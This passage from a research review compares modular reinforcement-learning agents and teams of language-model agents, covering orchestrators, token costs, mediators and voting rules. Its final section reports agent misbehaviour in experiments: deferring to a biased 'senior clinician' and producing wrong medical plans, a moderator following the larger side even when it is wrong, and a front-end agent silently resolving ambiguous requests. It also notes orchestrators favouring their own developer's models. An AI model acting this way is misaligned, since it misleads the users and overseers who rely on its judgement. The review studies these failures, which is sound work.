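D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴),

where each d is a level's distance from its target. A module's reward used the same formula with only one level, which simplifies to d². Suppose one level is 1 unit off target and the other three are correct. Putting it right earns 1 point under either formula. But if the fourth level is stuck at 20, which is 15 units off, the same correction reduces D only from 225.002 to 225. The monolithic agent then earns about 0.002 points, while the module still earns 1.

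The change therefore removed most of the monolithic agent's incentive to look after its other needs. That would explain why it didn't recover, though not necessarily why its levels were disturbed. A fairer test would reward the monolithic agent with the plain sum of the four modules' rewards, so fixing one level would leave the incentives for the others unchanged.

The modules used Q-learning, which is prone to the illusion of control, but their discount factor of 0.5 weakens the illusion. In the example with two parcels, that factor would reduce the value of waiting to 5 + 5 = 10, no more than the value of picking one up. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the modules would do on tasks that require longer planning.

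The journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested more environments and reached similar conclusions about exploration and changing conditions. It also found that modular agents still coped well as the number of conflicting needs increased. Its analysis attributes this to built-in exploration and a more efficient representation of the problem.

### Modules written by different people

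Dulberg and colleagues gave every module the same kind of reward, so it made sense to add the modules' Q-values. When the modules' reward scales differ, a learned arbiter like Simpkins and Isbell's works better than adding. They built it for a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a 5 × 5 grid. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be in any of 25 squares, so a single learner has to handle 25³ = 15,625 situations. The food module uses only the positions of the rabbit and the food, and the wolf module uses only those of the rabbit and the wolf, so each handles 25² = 625 situations.

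The learned arbiter and one that added the modules' values reached similar scores when the modules had matching rewards. When the wolf module's rewards were multiplied by ten, only the adding arbiter did worse. The learned arbiter followed the wolf module when the wolf was close and the food module otherwise. It performed equally well with Q-learning and Sarsa modules.

This robustness reduces the saving in memory. If the arbiter considers the whole situation, it needs a value for each of the two modules in all 15,625 situations, or 31,250 values. A single learner with four possible actions needs 62,500. An arbiter with four modules would also need 62,500, unless it could ignore part of the situation, as the modules do.

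Simpkins and Isbell didn't present results for a single learner. They relied on a 2003 study by Sprague and Ballard, which found that combined modules did better than a single learner on this problem. They described their test world as small and called for larger ones.

### When confidence is a poor guide

An arbiter that follows the most confident module can do worse than one that picks at random. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, found this on Acrobot, a standard test in which a program swings a two-part pendulum until its tip reaches a set height. The program loses a point for each step and has at most 500 steps per attempt, so a score of −500 means failure.

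Liu trained eight networks separately on this task and turned the record of each one's behaviour into a bank of rules, such as "in condition c, take action a". A rule's confidence was the share of occasions on which the network had taken that action in that condition. An arbiter then looked up the rules that matched the current condition and followed the most confident one. The matching rules disagreed on 89% of steps. Over 100 test episodes, the average scores were:

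| Arbiter's choice | Rules from actions sampled in training | Rules from each network's top-ranked action |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident rule | −443 | −142 |
| Random matching rule | −187 | −234 |

Entirely random actions scored −499, so the original rules contained useful information, but ranking them by confidence made poor use of it. The networks chose actions partly by chance during training, but in the test each network on its own would always take its top-ranked action. When Liu rebuilt the bank of rules from those top-ranked actions, the confident arbiter beat the random one. The rules covered about as many conditions as before and disagreed almost as often, so the gain came from the change in recommended actions. On CartPole, a pole-balancing test, the same change slightly lowered the confident arbiter's score, from 206 to 191.

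Confidence in Liu's experiment measured how regularly a network took an action, not how well the action turned out. An arbiter for rival modules could likewise mistake a strong or consistent request for evidence of a good action. But Liu's eight networks all had the same goal and differed only in how to reach it, so the experiment tests arbitration but not whether competing goals help.

### Modules in a robot swarm

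Shtossel and Kaminka (2026), in *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, used modules to save memory, because small swarm robots may have only a few kilobytes. Their simulated robots had eight distance sensors, each reporting whether another robot was close. One learner using all eight sensors would have to distinguish 2⁸ = 256 situations. The researchers instead gave each sensor its own learner, which had to distinguish only two situations, for a total of 16. If the sensors also reported which way a neighbour was heading, the totals would be 43,046,721 for one learner and 72 for eight.

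When robots came too close, each of the eight learners recommended a direction. A fixed procedure, called the *council*, combined the recommendations into probabilities and used them to pick a direction at random. All eight learners then got the same reward. Like Liu's networks, they had the same objective but different information.

The robots collected pucks and carried them to a base. Shtossel and Kaminka tested groups of 4 to 36 robots in three simulated arenas, with 12 simulated hours of training and 20 runs for each test. They compared the modular robots with robots that learned from the full set of situations and with others that followed a fixed collision-avoidance rule:

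- With the base in the middle, all methods performed about equally well with up to 12 robots. From about 28 robots, the full learner did better, while the modular robots matched the fixed rule.
- With the base in a corner, the modular robots beat the full learner when the arena was less crowded but lost their advantage as it filled up.
- With two bases, the modular robots did better than robots that moved at random but had difficulty keeping up with the fixed rule.

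Shtossel and Kaminka suspect that having two bases made each sensor's reading ambiguous, and that the council's random draw then turned this ambiguity into inconsistent behaviour. When they switched from a reward aligned with the whole swarm's performance to one based only on a robot's own time, the full learner did much worse, but the modular robots unexpectedly did about as well as before. They have no explanation for this, and they haven't tested the method on physical robots.

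### How strong were the single-objective agents?

A modular agent can look good because it is compared with a weak baseline. In Liu's Acrobot test, the rebuilt rule bank scored −142, while every individual network scored −500 when it took its top-ranked action. The gap was smaller when the same networks chose actions according to their probabilities, with the best of them scoring −332 and a combination that averaged all eight scoring −229. None of these systems reached the test's usual target of −100. On CartPole, four of the eight networks achieved the maximum score of 500 on their own, while the arbiter scored 206 with the original rules.

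The monolithic agent in the homeostasis study is a better baseline because the researchers tuned it and matched its size to the modular agent's. But it was a basic design that explored by taking random actions. The modular agent's clearest advantage was that it hardly needed random actions, so a monolithic agent with a better exploration method might close much of that gap. The comparison also changed two things at once, because the modular agent had four networks as well as four rewards.

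Dividing an agent into separate networks can help even when those networks don't have competing goals. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* trained agents on a single navigation task and found that those with more specialised modules learned better and adapted better to unfamiliar versions of the task. An experimenter could separate the effect of dividing the network from the effect of giving its parts different goals by testing one network and four networks, each with combined and separate rewards. If four networks did as well with a combined reward as with separate rewards, the benefit would come from the division.

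Evidence from larger problems is limited. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* cites a system that split the video game Pac-Man into hundreds of subtasks and trained them in parallel, so an agent can have many modules. But a game has a single score that can be divided among the modules, while an agent with separate needs has no such score. None of the studies described here shows modules with conflicting goals beating a well-tuned single-objective agent on a large, realistic task.

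Modules with their own objectives are well established in machine control, but usually in designs that limit conflict between them. *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* describes a popular method that trains one part of a network to predict the next sensor readings while another part learns to complete the task. The predictions help the agent learn from less experience, but the predicting part doesn't compete to choose the action. In another common design, a high-level controller sets goals for a low-level one, and the high-level objective takes priority.

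## When does a coordinator improve a team of language-model agents that share a goal?

In a team of language-model agents, one agent, called the orchestrator, can set goals for the others by splitting a task into subtasks and assigning them. It then merges or checks the results. Because the agents usually all work on the same task, experiments on these teams show how well they divide work and catch errors, but not whether a coordinator can reconcile conflicting purposes.

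A language-model agent works in a loop, in which it reads its instructions and the record of what has happened so far, takes an action such as a web search, and reads the result. The text it can take into account at once is its *context window*, measured in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A team has several context windows, so it can read more in total than one agent. But each agent learns about the others' work only through messages, which leave things out.

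### Opposite advice from two developers

In June 2025, two AI companies published conflicting advice about teams of agents a day apart. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), published by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, advised developers against them. In Yan's example, an orchestrator has to produce a copy of the video game Flappy Bird, and it asks one subagent for a moving background and another for a bird. The first misunderstands and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Giving both subagents the full history of the task would prevent the misunderstanding, but the bird and the background could still clash in style, because neither subagent can see what the other is doing. As Yan put it, "actions carry implicit decisions". He recommended a single agent that does everything in order,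 with a second model to summarise the history if the task is very long.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a research project and creates subagents to search in parallel. On the company's internal test, a Claude Opus 4 lead with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team divided the companies among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

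The two companies disagreed less than their advice suggests. Anthropic said that most coding tasks were a poor fit for teams because coding work has fewer parts that can be done in parallel. Yan had no objection to subagents that only look things up and answer questions. Neither post, however, compared the designs on equal token budgets. In Anthropic's analysis, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. A team may therefore do better mainly because it uses more tokens.

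### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out to separate the effect of a team's structure from the effects of its model, tools and budget. The 2026 revision of their study covers 260 combinations of model, test and design. The teams usually had three working agents, and the designs differed in who exchanged messages:

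| Design | Who exchanges messages | How it produces an answer | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | The agent answers | 7.2 |
| Independent agents | Nobody | The system joins their answers together without comparing them | 11.4 |
| Peers | Every agent with every other | The agents debate until they agree | 26.1 |
| Orchestrated team | The orchestrator with each agent | The orchestrator checks and combines the results | 27.7 |
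| Hybrid | As above, with some messages between agents | The orchestrator checks and combines the results | 44.3 |

A turn is one step of reasoning and response. The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model was no longer available for two of the six tests.

Kim and colleagues say that they gave every design the same budget, an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt, but other figures in their study are inconsistent with this. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the orchestrated team's three subagents could take three steps each in up to five rounds, or 45 in total. The two had almost equal overall success rates, but the single agent achieved 3.1 times as many successes per token, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. If so, the budgets favoured the teams, and the study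 gives stronger evidence where a team did worse than the single agent than where it did better.

### Why finance gained and crafting lost

The results depended heavily on the task. The table shows average success rates, with the change relative to a single agent in brackets:

| Task | Single agent | Orchestrated team | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (+80.8%) | 61% (+74.5%) |
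| Web browsing | 32% | 32% (+0.2%) | 35% (+9.2%) |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% (−1.2%) | 66% (+5.6%) |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% (−3.1%) | 49% (−5.4%) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% (−19.2%) | 32% (−6.5%) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 28% (−50.3%) | 33% (−41.5%) |

Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at crafting, from 39% worse for the hybrid to 70% worse for independent agents. One of these tasks is to make a diorite wall in the video game Minecraft. A single agent needs three turns to look up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three pattern), move the blocks onto the crafting grid, and craft the wall.

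An orchestrator splits a crafting task among three agents. One researches the recipe, although looking it up is instantaneous. Another checks which materials are available, although every agent can already see them. Only the third agent's job, the crafting itself, is necessary. The messages between the agents use tokens that could have gone to reasoning. Splitting the task also saves no time, because each step depends on the one before.

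Financial questions divide more naturally into separate tasks. When a single agent researched a merger, it searched the news, looked briefly at company filings, and then followed one lead after another without searching broadly enough. In the orchestrated team, one agent researched the news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effect on operations. The orchestrator needed only their conclusions, and each agent could do most of its work without knowing what the others had found, much like the parts of the nearly decomposable systems that Simon described.

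But most of the gain in finance didn't require an orchestrator. Independent agents, whose answers nobody compared, improved on the single agent by 57%, about 70% of the orchestrated team's gain. Peers achieved more than 90% of the orchestrated team's gain. Much of the benefit therefore came from having several agents search at once. Coordination mattered more in web browsing, where independent agents did 35% worse than a single agent. Joining three answers together may help with a financial question that has several parts, but it helps little when a question has one right answer.

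Kim and colleagues also scored each test for complexity, and found that complexity alone didn't predict the results. Teams gained the most on financial analysis and lost the most on crafting, though the two tests had similar scores (0.407 and 0.419). The scores are hard to use as a guide because they were calculated partly from how badly teams had done on each test.

### When one agent already does well

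According to Kim and colleagues, a team tends not to improve on a single agent that already succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks. In software repair, for example, an orchestrator raised the success rate of GPT-5 nano, a small model, from 5% to 35%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 75% to 70%. A capable agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, while coordination still takes effort.

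The rule fits 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test in software repair and command-line work when the single agent is compared with the best of the four teams. This comparison favors the teams, because luck is likely to have raised the highest of four uncertain scores. Each score also comes from only 20 tasks, so its 95% confidence interval typically extends about 20 percentage points either way. A single agent that scored low by chance would appear to need a team.

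Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, but their statistics support it less strongly than that suggests. The factor that passed both of their stricter checks was the single agent's success rate, which mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams. A different factor measures whether adding agents helps less as that success rate rises. Its p-value, the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, was 0.105 after allowing for there being only six tests and 0.084 after correcting for the number of factors tested, both above the usual limit of 0.05.

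The study's full statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in success rates across combinations it was not fitted to. A much simpler version, which uses only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so measuring messages, redundancy and errors added very little. The full model picked the best design for 87% of held-out combinations, but these came from the same six tests as the data it was fitted to. For each of three newer language models, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid design would do best.

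The software results are also less reliable because they come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated it as flawed in September 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Remembered solutions could raise a single agent's score, and faulty tests could hide a team's improvements, so small differences on this benchmark are weak evidence either way.

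### Catching errors and adding new ones

An orchestrator can check its subagents' work before using it. Kim and colleagues measured the effect in two ways, with very different results.

The first measure uses the *trace*, the full record of what the agents wrote and did. The researchers used the tokens in these records to estimate how much extra work errors caused as they spread, with a single agent set at 1. Independent agents scored 17.2, peers 7.8, the hybrid 5.1 and the orchestrated team 4.4. These figures suggest that an orchestrator cuts the spread of errors to about a quarter of its level among independent agents.

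The second measure divides a team's failure rate by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their overall success rates imply failure rates of 53.4% for a single agent, 63.0% for independent agents and 53.7% for the orchestrated team, which give ratios of 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for the orchestrated team. An orchestrator therefore prevents the extra failures that independent agents produce, but does no better than a single agent. This measure is more useful than the trace measure to someone who cares about finished tasks. In the statistical model, the trace measure had no significant effect of its own on success.

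Checking reduced some kinds of error. With an orchestrator, the rate of logical contradictions fell from a baseline of 12.3–18.7% to 9.1%, and the rate of failures to use facts that an agent had already established fell from 15.8–25.2% to 8.3%. But teams introduced coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashes over who should do what. The rate of these failures was 1.8% with an orchestrator, 3.2% among peers and 12.4% in the hybrid, which had the most complicated rules for communication.

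Cemri and colleagues studied such failures in more detail in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They examined more than 1,600 traces from seven popular software frameworks for agent teams, working on coding, mathematics and general tasks. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, summarise their findings. Cemri and colleagues identified 14 types of failure in three groups:

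- Faults in the system's design, such as vague instructions, unclear roles and missing constraints.
- Misalignment between agents, such as failed communication, conflicting objectives and different ideas of the current state of the work.
- Gaps in checking, such as accepting an output without testing it.

They attributed 79% of the failures to specification and coordination. The coordination failures show that agents can end up with conflicting objectives even when they share a task, because each works from its own version of it. But a catalogue of team failures can't show whether a single agent would have succeeded. It also can't show that better coordination would have prevented those failures, since a stronger model might have coped with the same vague instructions.

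When a team fails, it is often hard to tell which agent made the decisive mistake, because one invented fact or misdirected message can pass through several rounds of work (Qi, Ma and colleagues, *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, 2026).

### What messages use up

Compared with a single agent, independent agents took 58% more turns, peers 263% more, the orchestrated team 285% more and the hybrid 515% more. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to these averages,

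T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

where T is the number of turns and n the number of agents. Because the exponent is above 1, turns grow faster than the team does. The curve predicts 157 turns for ten agents, about 22 times as many as a single agent took. That is an extrapolation, since the main experiments used at most four agents. In a separate test with up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less and less from an orchestrated team of more than five.

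Extra messages also help less and less. Success levelled off at around 0.4 messages per turn, roughly the rate in both the peer and orchestrated teams. The hybrid team used 60% more turns than the orchestrated team, with no significant difference in success.

Anthropic's figures for its own products are similar. A single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team used about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic concluded that teams make economic sense only for valuable tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which studies larger organisations of agents, found that as agents were added, the number of public messages grew faster than the number of agents, while the amount of code grew more slowly.

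An orchestrator that delegates badly raises the cost of running the team. Early versions of Anthropic's system created 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent told subagents only to research "the semiconductor shortage", one investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic then had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an answer format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It also added rules that finding a simple fact should take one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, while complex research might need more than ten subagents.

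### Did coordination help, or extra information?

A team may beat a single agent because it coordinated well or because it saw more information. Ao and colleagues proved in 2026 that an experiment can't tell these explanations apart if the two designs differ in their tools, the documents they retrieve or the length of their records. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, who describe this result, say they know of no earlier study of agent teams that avoids the problem. Kim and colleagues gave every design the same tools, but three agents with 45 steps can open more documents than one agent with 10. Their result for finance therefore doesn't show that a team would have made better use of the same documents.

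With information held equal, theory favours one agent. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) sets out a theorem that applies when agents receive no new information from outside. An ideal decision-maker with the whole record then does at least as well as any network of agents passing messages. The loss from relying on messages is

I(Y; H | M),

the information that the full history H still contains about the answer Y once the messages M are known. Suppose a subagent's research shows which of four equally likely companies is the right answer, but its report narrows the choice only to two. The history contains 2 bits of information about the answer and the report only 1, so the loss is 1 bit. A report that names the company loses nothing, however short it is.

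Unlike ideal decision-makers, real models tend to overlook details in long records, so a good summary can help a model even though it contains less information. The results in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) fit this account. The paper compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that require several facts, using three model families and giving the single agent and each team the same number of reasoning tokens. The single agent matched or beat the teams unless its ability to use its context was badly degraded. The paper concludes that extra computation and better use of context explain many of the gains reported for teams.

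Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested five ways of coordinating copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents forecast the outcomes of 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The questions were all settled after the model's training data ended, and the agents couldn't search the web. Each set-up had the same tools, prompt template and limit on the length of each response, though the total computation varied. No difference between any two set-ups was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With only 100 questions, the test could have missed real differences, so it is more useful as a demonstration of a method than as evidence of which kind of coordination is best.

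### Tests with newer models

Kim and colleagues repeated the web-browsing test with three newer models:

| Model | Single agent | Orchestrated team | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% |

An orchestrator helped all three models on this test, although it had made almost no difference on average to the older models. Models that did better as single agents gained less, as the 45% rule would suggest. For GPT-5.2, however, the gain was about three tasks in a hundred. Gemini 3 Flash was also tested on software repair and command-line tasks, where it did well alone. An orchestrator lowered its success rate from 80% to 75% on the first and from 60% to 50% on the second, differences of only one and two tasks out of 20.

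Reviewing files is one task that benefits from delegation. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), six models reviewed files in which the researchers had planted defects. Across 1,200 runs, agents working alone reported 49.9% of the defects, and agents told to use subagents reported 69.6%. The teams also read more of the material, which probably explains much of the difference. Reading files is easy to divide because one agent's reading doesn't interfere with another's.

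Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Delegation* that accuracy did not consistently improve when an orchestrator delegated web searches. For questions about events after the orchestrator's training data ended, delegating could make the answers much worse, while the same model did much better when it used the search tool directly. The orchestrator sometimes distorted the question when passing it on, and information got lost between agents. An orchestrator that lacks the relevant knowledge may be unable to write a good instruction, and the subagent then searches for the wrong thing.

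Larger teams seem to be worthwhile when their work can be checked reliably. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested GPT-5 on writing code that has to pass formal verification, using a team that splits each problem into smaller goals. A developer with a larger budget can let one system work longer or start a second copy from scratch. Working longer was the better choice up to about 1,200 model calls for the team, but only up to about 22 for agents that worked step by step. When a subagent reaches its goal in such a system, the rest of the team can build on the result, whereas nobody can verify a financial summary so strictly.

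Yan has also changed his advice. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reports that Cognition now uses teams, but mostly ones in which a single agent makes all the changes and the others contribute analysis. When one copy of Devin reviews code written by another, it finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The review works best when the reviewer knows nothing about how the code was written, which goes against Yan's earlier principle of sharing context. He suggests that a reviewer with a short context notices more and questions instructions that the first agent simply followed. The first agent then uses its knowledge of the task to decide which reported bugs matter. Cognition doesn't say how many of the same bugs a single agent would have found by rechecking its own work, so the figures don't measure the benefit of a second agent.

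Cognition also lets a manager agent split large projects among several copies of Devin. Yan considers this more practical than letting agents negotiate freely, which he calls "mostly a distraction". The managers needed a lot of adjustment because they gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on and acted as if the other agents could see everything they could.

Some developers now train orchestrators specifically to delegate. In a system described in *SearchSwarm* (2026), the developers of the Kimi models use reinforcement learning to improve how the main agent assigns tasks, while leaving its subagents unchanged. Better assignment may not be enough to improve the finished work. In *DecisionBench* (2026), orchestrators could pass subtasks to a range of other models. When they could look up information about those models, the share of subtasks they sent to the most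 suitable model rose from 14.2% to 29.5%, but the quality of the finished work stayed about the same. Orchestrators also tended to favour models from their own developer.

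## Can a coordinator settle disputes between language-model agents with different goals?

Suppose three agents are planning a festival, and each represents a different community. The first community wants a large performance at midday, open photography and a banquet at round tables. The second requires complete silence at midday, bare feet in the sacred areas and strictly separate vegetarian food. The third insists on shoes for safety, consent before photographs and a buffet. Dividing the work better can help a team with one shared task, but it would not make these demands compatible.

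In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues designed this dispute to test whether a mediator could end it. In each of ten rounds, the three agents stated their positions. A fourth agent then summarised them, listed the conflicts and scored the group's progress towards a joint plan from 0 to 10, with 8 counting as success. In one of two versions, the researchers also prompted the fourth agent to propose compromises, such as moving the performance to leave part of midday silent, or laying special flooring that would make bare feet as safe as shoes.

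Each version ran three times. With only a summary, scores stayed near 5 in two runs and sometimes passed 8 after round 7 in the third. In one run the first agent moved its performance from noon to 11 o'clock, but the group still didn't settle. With proposed compromises, scores in all three runs rose within two or three rounds and then mostly stayed between 9 and 10.

Six runs is a small sample, though the results all went in the same direction. A bigger problem is that the mediator also scored the plans, and its score was the only measure of success. The prompt that told it to propose compromises may also have led it to give higher scores to plans that contained its own ideas. A fairer test would have a separate judge score the final plans without knowing which version had produced them.

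### Two agents and one set of batteries

In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) measured outcomes with formulas that no mediator controlled. Two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shared the diesel generators and batteries of a simulated power grid. One agent aimed to keep electricity cheap, and the other aimed to save fuel and keep the batteries charged in case of trouble. At 7 p.m., the cheapest plan was to run the generators at 0.6 megawatts and discharge the batteries at about 0.34 megawatts. The most resilient plan was to switch the generators off and charge the batteries at the same rate.

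The researchers tried three ways of settling this. The agents could negotiate directly, or a language-model mediator could collect their proposals and suggest compromises. The third method was a fixed procedure that took a weighted average of the proposals, with each agent's weight equal to

(distance from its first proposal to the last compromise) / (distance from its new proposal to the last compromise).

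The formula gives more weight to agents that change their requests. For the generators alone, the first compromise is 0.3, the midpoint between the cost agent's request of 0.6 and the resilience agent's request of 0. If the cost agent then lowers its request to 0.45 and the resilience agent stays at 0, their weights are 2 and 1, and the next compromise is (2 × 0.45 + 1 × 0)/3 = 0.3. With equal weights, the cost agent's concession would have lowered the compromise to 0.225, closer to the resilience agent's request.

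Over 20 trials of each method, the average scores were as follows, where 1 is an agent's best possible outcome and 0 its worst:

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the opening demands | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Every method left both agents better off than if they had split the difference at the midpoint. That was possible because the batteries mattered more to the cost agent than the generators did, so it could give up diesel in return for some battery power.

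Direct negotiation reached outcomes where neither agent could do better without the other doing worse, while the mediator and other more structured methods fell short of that. Poudel and colleagues found that structure made results more consistent from run to run and shared the sacrifices more evenly within each run. Yet the average gap between the two agents was 0.07 under direct negotiation and 0.12 with the mediator. The lopsided bargains in direct negotiation presumably favoured one agent in some runs and the other in the rest, which would narrow the average gap. Two parties who bargain every evening might accept that, but the imbalance would matter a good deal in a single large decision.

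In one trial of the fixed procedure, the agents never agreed. The resilience agent cut its flexibility from 0.3 to 0.02 and would not let the batteries switch from charging to discharging. After ten rounds, the procedure decided what the grid would do by imposing its last weighted average.

These results cover one hour on one simulated grid. A single program with both formulas could also have calculated all the efficient outcomes, as the researchers did to check the agents' results. Negotiation is useful mainly when the owners of the two systems won't reveal their objectives.

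### Voting in place of mediation

A designer who distrusts a mediator's judgement can use a voting rule instead. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for recommendation systems such as travel planners, in which separate agents might represent the traveller, local businesses and residents worried about overcrowding. Each agent ranks the options, and a published rule combines the rankings. Forster and colleagues argue that in open negotiation, agents that speak early or argue fluently can dominate, and it is hard to trace how the group reached its decision. Anyone with the ballots can recalculate the result of a vote. The agents also would not see one another's preferences, because visible votes could encourage strategic voting. The researchers have not yet tested the design.

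Not all of the rules they consider would help the delivery robot. Copeland's rule counts how many rivals each option beats head to head, and each of the robot's routes beats exactly one. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the voters' pairwise preferences, and three rankings tie with four contradictions each. But these rules at least make the tie visible. A language model asked to mediate could write a persuasive case for route A, and a reader might never learn that B and C had equal support.

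Few studies directly compare mediation with combining numerical preferences. According to Forster and colleagues, Uchoa and colleagues (2026) found that mediation can favour marginalised groups, while combining preferences tends to raise overall benefit. The study tested only one method of combining preferences, and other work has found that different voting rules give very different results. The comparison therefore shows that the choice of approach affects who gains, but not which approach is better.

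Voting also can't produce an option that nobody has listed, but a mediator can, as the special flooring shows. It would make sense to let a mediator propose options and the parties vote on them, provided they could also vote to keep their existing arrangement.

*CoopEval* (2026) describes another combination, in which the players vote on the mediator. Each proposed mediator is a fixed rule that acts for any player who delegates to it. Suppose two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. Without a mediator, each player earns more by defecting. A mediator could cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. A player whose opponent has delegated then earns 3 by delegating too, and at most 1 otherwise. If the opponent hasn't delegated, the mediator defects, so delegating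 is no worse than defecting directly. The mediator changes what each player gains by cooperating rather than persuading anyone, and it works only if players can't take back a move once they have delegated it.

### Do facilitators bring people closer to agreement?

Results from experiments with people differ from those at the festival. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote its own rules for facilitating conversations among three people. It based them on transcripts and participants' feedback, and revised them according to which interventions another model preferred. The resulting 53 rules include staying silent during rapid exchanges and asking one person at a time a single focused question.

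The researchers used these rules with 154 new groups and compared those groups with 144 earlier ones whose facilitator had followed hand-written prompts. Reported friction fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale, and the facilitator wrote 29% fewer words. Agreement did not improve. The share of groups that unanimously chose a charity fell from 88.2% to 83.8%, and the share of negotiations that ended in a valid division of money fell from 84.6% to 76.8%, though both drops could be due to chance. The groups weren't randomly assigned. All of them had a facilitator, so the study can't show how groups would have done without one.

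Liu and colleagues also cite earlier live studies in which participants liked facilitation, but it rarely improved consensus and sometimes quietly steered the outcome. A facilitator may therefore make a dispute more pleasant without resolving it.

### Deferring to the wrong agent

Agents that easily accept a mediator's good suggestions may accept bad ones just as easily. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, five agents handled a medical case in sequence. The second applied clinical guidelines and found the right treatment. The third played a senior clinician with strong biases and recommended a worse treatment, but had no power to decide anything. The last two audited the case and wrote the final plan. In ten runs that didn't mention the clinician's standing, the final plan was always right. In ten more, the prompts of the last two agents described the clinician as highly experienced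 but warned that authorities can be wrong, and the final plan was wrong every time.

The number of agents on each side can have a similar effect on a moderator. In a dispute over an overheating phone, analyst agents who had read customer reviews wanted to slow the processor, while engineer agents had found the software bug responsible. A moderator that initially favoured fixing the software faced seven analysts and three engineers, and wrongly chose to slow the processor in all four runs. When it initially favoured slowing the processor and faced seven engineers and three analysts, it switched to the software fix in three of four runs. The moderator usually followed the larger side, whether that side was right or wrong, so a party could improve its chances by sending more agents. In a related test, seven agents relied on popular news coverage and three checked specialist sources. The agent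 that summarised their findings called a false story true in six of ten runs.

A central agent can also hide a problem from everyone else. When the researchers gave GPT-4o an ambiguous travel or trading request directly, it asked what the user meant. When the same model worked as the front end of a team, it never asked in any of the four scenarios, run three times each. For example, it picked one of the many places called Springfield and passed on a plan. The prompts gave each agent a job but didn't mention asking questions, so an explicit instruction to ask might fix this.

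Letting the other agents see the user's request is a remedy with a drawback. In a market-research task, workers who could see the request as well as their own assignments duplicated more of one another's work.

### What goes wrong with nobody in charge?

Some disputes arise only because nobody can assign the work. Huang and colleagues gave three agents a project with three steps, two of which paid very little for the time they took. The agents knew the project would fail if any step remained unclaimed after five rounds, but all three runs failed because agents kept leaving the unattractive steps to somebody else. A coordinator could have assigned those steps in one message.

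Five agents sharing a server did little better. The server could provide 20 units of computing power, and each agent could request between 2 and 8. If the total went over 20, each agent received

its request × (20 / total requests)².

When all five agents ask for 4 units, each gets 4, but when all ask for 8, each gets only 8 × (20/40)² = 2. Even so, a single agent always does best by asking for 8. If the others ask for 4 each, it receives 8 × (20/24)², or about 5.6. The researchers tried one prompt that put each agent's own performance first, a second that put avoiding overload first, and a third that gave no order of priority. The second and third reduced the waste, but none of the prompts eliminated it, whereas limiting every agent to 4 units would have done so.

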